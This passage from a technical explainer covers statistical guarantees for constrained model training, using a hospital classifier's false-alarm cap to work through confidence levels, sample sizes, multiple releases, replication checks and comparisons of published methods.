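With too few records, the price can become infinite. Suppose the hospital also requires 80% recall, and no model that achieves it flags fewer than 9% of healthy patients. A rate of 9% is 1.75 standard errors below the cap when $n$ is 2,500, so the highest confidence level available is about 96%. In general, if $r$ is the lowest achievable rate, the hospital needs

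$$n \ge \frac{z_\alpha^2\, r(1-r)}{(0.1-r)^2}$$

healthy patients, which comes to about 2,200 for 95% confidence and 5,400 for 99.5%. Calibrated training doesn't report that a level is out of reach. The multiplier just keeps growing, and the developer has to notice.

### A stricter limit, a higher level or a smaller share

A hospital that wants a "safer" model can change the limit, the confidence level or the violation share, and each has a different effect.

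| Change | What it improves | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the cap from 10% to 9%, at 95% confidence | The false-alarm rate of nearly every model | At most 202 flags among 2,500, and about 47 extra errors per 10,000 |
| Raise confidence in the 10% cap from 95% to 99% | The share of data sets that lead to a compliant model | At most 217 flags, and about 33 extra errors |
| Reduce the share of patients who may suffer serious harm from 1% to 0.1% | The number of seriously harmed patients | 2,995 clean test cases instead of 299, and a model that can pass |

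If doctors complain that one false alarm in ten is too many, raising the confidence level won't help much. It will lower the typical true rate from 9.1% to 8.7%, and that improvement will disappear with more data.

With a fixed amount of data, the limit and the confidence level are partly interchangeable. A model that flags 217 patients meets a 10% limit with 99% confidence and a 9.6% limit with 95% confidence. With 250,000 healthy patients, the measured rate can be at most 9.86% for 99% confidence in a 10% limit, but must still be at most 8.91% for 95% confidence in a 9% limit.

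The violation share and the confidence level are easy to confuse because both are probabilities. *Data-Driven Moment-Based Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2021) criticizes data-driven methods for making users choose a probability with which the chance constraint itself may fail. The paper argues that it is unclear what this probability should be or how to adjust the original constraint to compensate for it.

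One way to choose $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ is to fix the total risk for the next patient, including the risk of an unlucky data set, and divide it between them. For a total of 1%, an even division requires about 1,060 clean test cases. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.15% and $\varepsilon$ to 0.85% requires only 762, because the number depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$. This method is cautious because it assumes that every patient suffers serious harm whenever the guarantee fails.

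### Setting each one from its costs

The hospital should choose the limit and the violation share first, since they describe what it wants for its patients and don't depend on how much data it has.

A hospital can set the violation share by starting from the number of people harmed. If it sees 20,000 patients a year and would accept at most 20 cases of serious harm, the share is 0.1%. To set the limit on false alarms, it can use the multiplier, which measures how quickly other errors increase as the limit is lowered. At a multiplier of 0.25, lowering the limit by one percentage point adds 25 errors per 10,000 patients. If the hospital would gladly accept those errors to reduce false alarms by one point, the limit is too loose. The multiplier rises as the limit tightens, so the hospital should repeat the comparison after each change.

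The confidence level then depends on what a breach costs. Suppose any breach has the same cost $C$, however small it is, because the hospital would have to withdraw the model. The hospital wants the $z$ that minimises the price of the margin plus the expected cost of a breach:

$$\lambda^\star \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\, z + C\,\big(1-\Phi(z)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\phi(z) = \lambda^\star\sigma/(C\sqrt n)$, where $\phi$ is the normal density. For the hospital, 95% is the right level if a breach is as bad as about 145 extra errors per 10,000 patients, and 99% is right if it is as bad as about 560. If a breach is worth fewer than 38 extra errors, no margin pays for itself. More data justifies a higher level, because confidence gets cheaper. With 25,000 healthy patients and $C$ still at 145, the best level is 98.7%.

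The answer changes if the cost grows with the size of the breach. If each point above the cap costs $c$ times as much as one extra point of average loss, the best choice is

$$\alpha = \frac{\lambda^\star}{c}.$$

The sample size cancels, because more data shrinks the margin and the typical breach in the same proportion. With a multiplier of 0.25, 95% confidence is right if $c$ is 5, meaning that being a point over the cap is 20 times as bad as the accuracy lost by tightening the cap by a point.

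Few hospitals can state these costs precisely, but rough estimates of $C$ and $c$ are good enough, because moving from 95% to 97.5% adds only four errors per 10,000 patients.

### Twenty releases

A confidence level applies to one run of the training procedure. If a company trains 20 models on 20 independent data sets at 95% confidence, the probability that all 20 stay within their caps is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. On average, one of the 20 exceeds its cap.

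For 95% confidence that all 20 comply, each needs a level of $0.95^{1/20}$, or about 99.7%. This corresponds to 2.80 standard errors and at most 211 flags, and it raises the number of extra errors from 24 to about 39 per 10,000 patients.

The calculation is different if the releases share data. If 20 hospitals use the same model and serve the same population, the training data is drawn only once, so either all of them comply or none do, and 95% is enough. A hospital that retrains every year on mostly the same records is somewhere between this case and fully independent releases.

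The company can also divide the 5% equally among the releases, as in the Bonferroni correction described earlier. Each release then gets a risk of 0.25% and can have at most 210 flags instead of 211. This method relies on the union bound, which holds however the releases are related. When failures are rare and roughly independent, a more elaborate calculation gains little. When failures usually happen together, the union bound is stricter than necessary.

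The bound needs accurate failure probabilities far in the tail. With a limit of 210 flags, a fixed model at exactly 10% would pass in about 0.36% of samples instead of 0.25%, so the total risk over 20 releases could reach about 7%. An exact binomial test on fresh patients avoids this error.

*CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a model for monitoring AI risk over time, uses the same method to keep three components of risk within budget over $T$ future steps. It limits each component's failure probability at each step to $\delta/3T$, minus an allowance for error in the predicted probabilities. If the total failure probability $\delta$ is 5% and there are 20 steps, the limit is 0.083% before subtracting the allowance. If the predictions can be off by 0.1 percentage points, the allowance is larger than the limit and no policy can meet the condition.

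The paper notes that splitting the risk equally between requirements is easy but need not be efficient, though the inefficiency can be small. Suppose the hospital wants 95% confidence that two requirements are both met, and each standard error of safety margin costs ten times as much for one as for the other. Allowing a 4.7% risk of missing the more costly requirement and a 0.3% risk of missing the other lowers the total cost by about 10% compared with an equal split.

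Thomas and colleagues note that a user who wants a joint guarantee over several requirements can combine them into a single requirement that is met only when all of them are met.

### Counting compliant models

A claimed level of 95% describes how often a training procedure produces a compliant model across many data sets, so one model can't confirm it. Sample-average training also produces a compliant model half the time. Even if a hospital knew that its model complied, that result would be only 1.9 times as likely under a 95% procedure as under sample-average training.

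To check the level, a developer has to repeat the whole procedure.

1. Choose a population in which the true value of the constraint can be calculated. This can be a simulation or a data set much larger than the training samples.
2. Draw a fresh training set of the size that the real project will use.
3. Run the entire pipeline on it, including any tuning, model selection and safety test.
4. Calculate the true false-alarm rate of the resulting model in the population, and record whether it meets the cap.
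5. Repeat many times, and compare the share of compliant models with the claimed level.

Step 3 works only if each repeat runs the whole pipeline. For example, if the real project will train 30 models and keep the best one, each repeat has to do the same.

With 100 repeats and a true level of 95%, the observed share of compliant models has a standard error of 2.2 points. An auditor who rejects the claim if 90 or fewer of the 100 models comply will wrongly reject a true 95% procedure about 3% of the time, but will catch a procedure whose true level is 90% only about 55% of the time. With 1,000 repeats, the standard error is 0.7 points, and an auditor who rejects at 938 or fewer will catch even a 93% procedure about 85% of the time. Training a large network 1,000 times may be unaffordable, so developers often have to check the procedure on a smaller model and hope the result carries over.

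### What distorts the count

Developers who have no population with known values often judge each model on a test set. This adds noise, which pulls the observed share towards 50%. If the training data contain $n$ healthy patients and each model has its own test set with $m$, a procedure with a margin of $z$ standard errors will *appear* to comply with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{1+n/m}}\right).$$

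For the hospital's 95% procedure, the apparent level is 75% with 500 healthy test patients, 88% with 2,500 and 94% with 25,000. A small test set can therefore make a 95% procedure look much less reliable than it is. It also makes a procedure that complies only 20% of the time look more reliable than it is.

Using the same test set for every repeat is worse, because the error no longer averages out, however many repeats are run. With a shared test set of 2,500 healthy patients, the apparent level is above 99% if the set happens to show rates one standard error too low, and 74% if it shows rates one standard error too high.

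Checking the claim by treating a large data set as the population can mislead. If a developer draws half of the records without replacement, the sample resembles the population too closely, and a 95% procedure appears to comply 99% of the time. Xue and colleagues avoided this in the Adult experiment by drawing with replacement. Even then, a sample half the size of the population includes about 39% of the population's distinct records. A neural network that memorises its training data would do well on those records, so the check would hide much of the overfitting. This matters little for the logistic regression they used, but for a neural network, the population should be many times larger than the training set.

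Repeated and related records cause trouble in both training and checking. If each patient contributes $k$ records, and the correlation between flags for the same patient is $r$, then $n$ records are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent ones. Suppose the 2,500 records come from 500 people with five visits each, and the correlation is 0.5. They are worth 833 independent records, so the true standard error is about 1 point instead of 0.6. A margin meant to give 95% confidence then gives about 83%. If the hospital has entered 1,250 people twice by mistake, the same margin gives 88%.

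A replication check that draws individual records won't reveal this, because drawing them individually makes them independent. The developer has to draw whole patients, with all their visits, or whole clinics if patients at the same clinic resemble each other.

A check can also break an assumption that would hold in real use. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) studies developers who retrain a model repeatedly in search of a less discriminatory version. Its algorithm puts an upper bound on the expected gain from retraining once more, so a developer can justify stopping. The bounds should fail in at most 5% of searches. In one test of a version that assumes unlimited data, the bounds failed fewer than 10 times among 225,000 simulated searches for each combination of data set and training method. But the paper reports other failure rates significantly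 above 5%, especially for methods from Fairlearn, a fairness toolkit.

The paper attributes these failures to its partly synthetic simulations, which drew from a finite set of earlier results and so violated one of the algorithm's assumptions. The paper says the assumption should hold in real searches, and the distribution of its results supports this, but the simulations can't confirm it. The 225,000 searches also came from only 45 subsamples of the data, with 5,000 searches each. If the failure rate differs between subsamples, the evidence is closer to 45 independent repeats than to 225,000.

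### How the methods compare

A useful comparison reports both the objective value of each method's solutions and how often they meet the requirement, since any method can look good on one alone. *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty* (Lam and Qian, 2019) reports both for linear problems with a chance constraint and a 95% confidence target.

They argue that most methods are too cautious because they try to guarantee every solution that passes the tightened constraint, when the user needs only one. For example, a linear requirement that involves ten independent normal quantities and may fail in 10% of cases needs a margin of 1.28 standard deviations. A common robust method instead protects against every point in a region that contains 90% of the joint distribution, which requires a margin of 4.0 standard deviations.

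Their alternative splits the data in two. It uses the first part to produce candidate solutions, from lax to strict, by varying a single setting, such as the size of a margin or the number of sampled cases enforced. It uses the second part to estimate how often each candidate violates the condition, then returns the candidate with the best objective value among those that pass after allowing for sampling error. Because the candidates differ in only one setting, this allowance doesn't have to grow much with the number of variables.

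The table shows results for a ten-variable problem, with candidates from the scenario approach. Lower costs are better, so −4.31 beats −3.90.

| Method | 200 observations: cost / share compliant | 500 observations: cost / share compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario approach, every case enforced | −3.90 / 99.7% | −3.28 / 100% |
| Validation, allowance covers all candidates | −4.31 / 94.0% | −4.10 / 98.7% |
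| Validation, allowance covers one candidate | −4.46 / 85.1% | −4.30 / 95.6% |
| Validation, no allowance | −4.91 / 44.7% | −4.69 / 62.0% |

The ordinary scenario approach got worse with more data because it enforces the condition on every observation, so more observations make it stricter. Its confidence level already exceeded the target at 200 observations. Validation without an allowance fell far short of 95%, as expected, because it picks the candidate with the lowest objective value among those that seem to comply.

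With 200 observations, the allowance for a single candidate also fell short. Lam and Qian say this was likely because only 50 observations were available for validation, and because there was about a 6% chance that even the strictest of the 150 candidates was unacceptable. A procedure that could return No Solution Found could avoid the second problem.

The gains were larger with 50 variables and 500 observations. FAST, an earlier method that also splits the data, reached a cost of −8.92 and always met the requirement. Validation with an allowance for one candidate reached a cost of −15.80 and met the requirement 98.0% of the time.

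Another method tested guards against every distribution whose mean and covariance lie within a set radius of the estimates. At the usual radius and with 200 observations, its solutions always met the requirement, with an objective value of −1.83 (lower is better). When the radius was selected by validation, it was zero. This improved the objective value to −2.73, and the solutions still always met the requirement. The method was already so cautious that the extra margin for estimation error had no benefit.

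In the newsvendor simulation described earlier, Lam also tested the standard radius for a divergence ball, which is about 3.1 standard errors when demand has five possible levels. With this radius, the bounds for all 20 order quantities held at once in 98.6% to 99.7% of runs, compared with 94.7% to 96.0% for the radius designed for simultaneous bounds. When demand followed a continuous distribution, the bounds still held at once in 94% to 97% of runs with the simultaneous radius. With the smallest radius, about 1.96 standard errors, they did so in only 84% of runs with 20 observations and 90% with 80.

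Neither study trained a machine-learning model. Xue and colleagues did, but they compared the calibrated constraint only with sample-average training and the two-dataset method. On the credit-default data, the two-dataset method complied more often than sample-average training but had a higher error rate, and only the calibrated constraint reached the chosen levels.

Comparisons that include a safety test should also report how often each method returns a model. A method that returns no model for any of the difficult data sets can have low error and perfect compliance on the rest. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025), whose algorithm may return No Solution Found, measures this rate separately.
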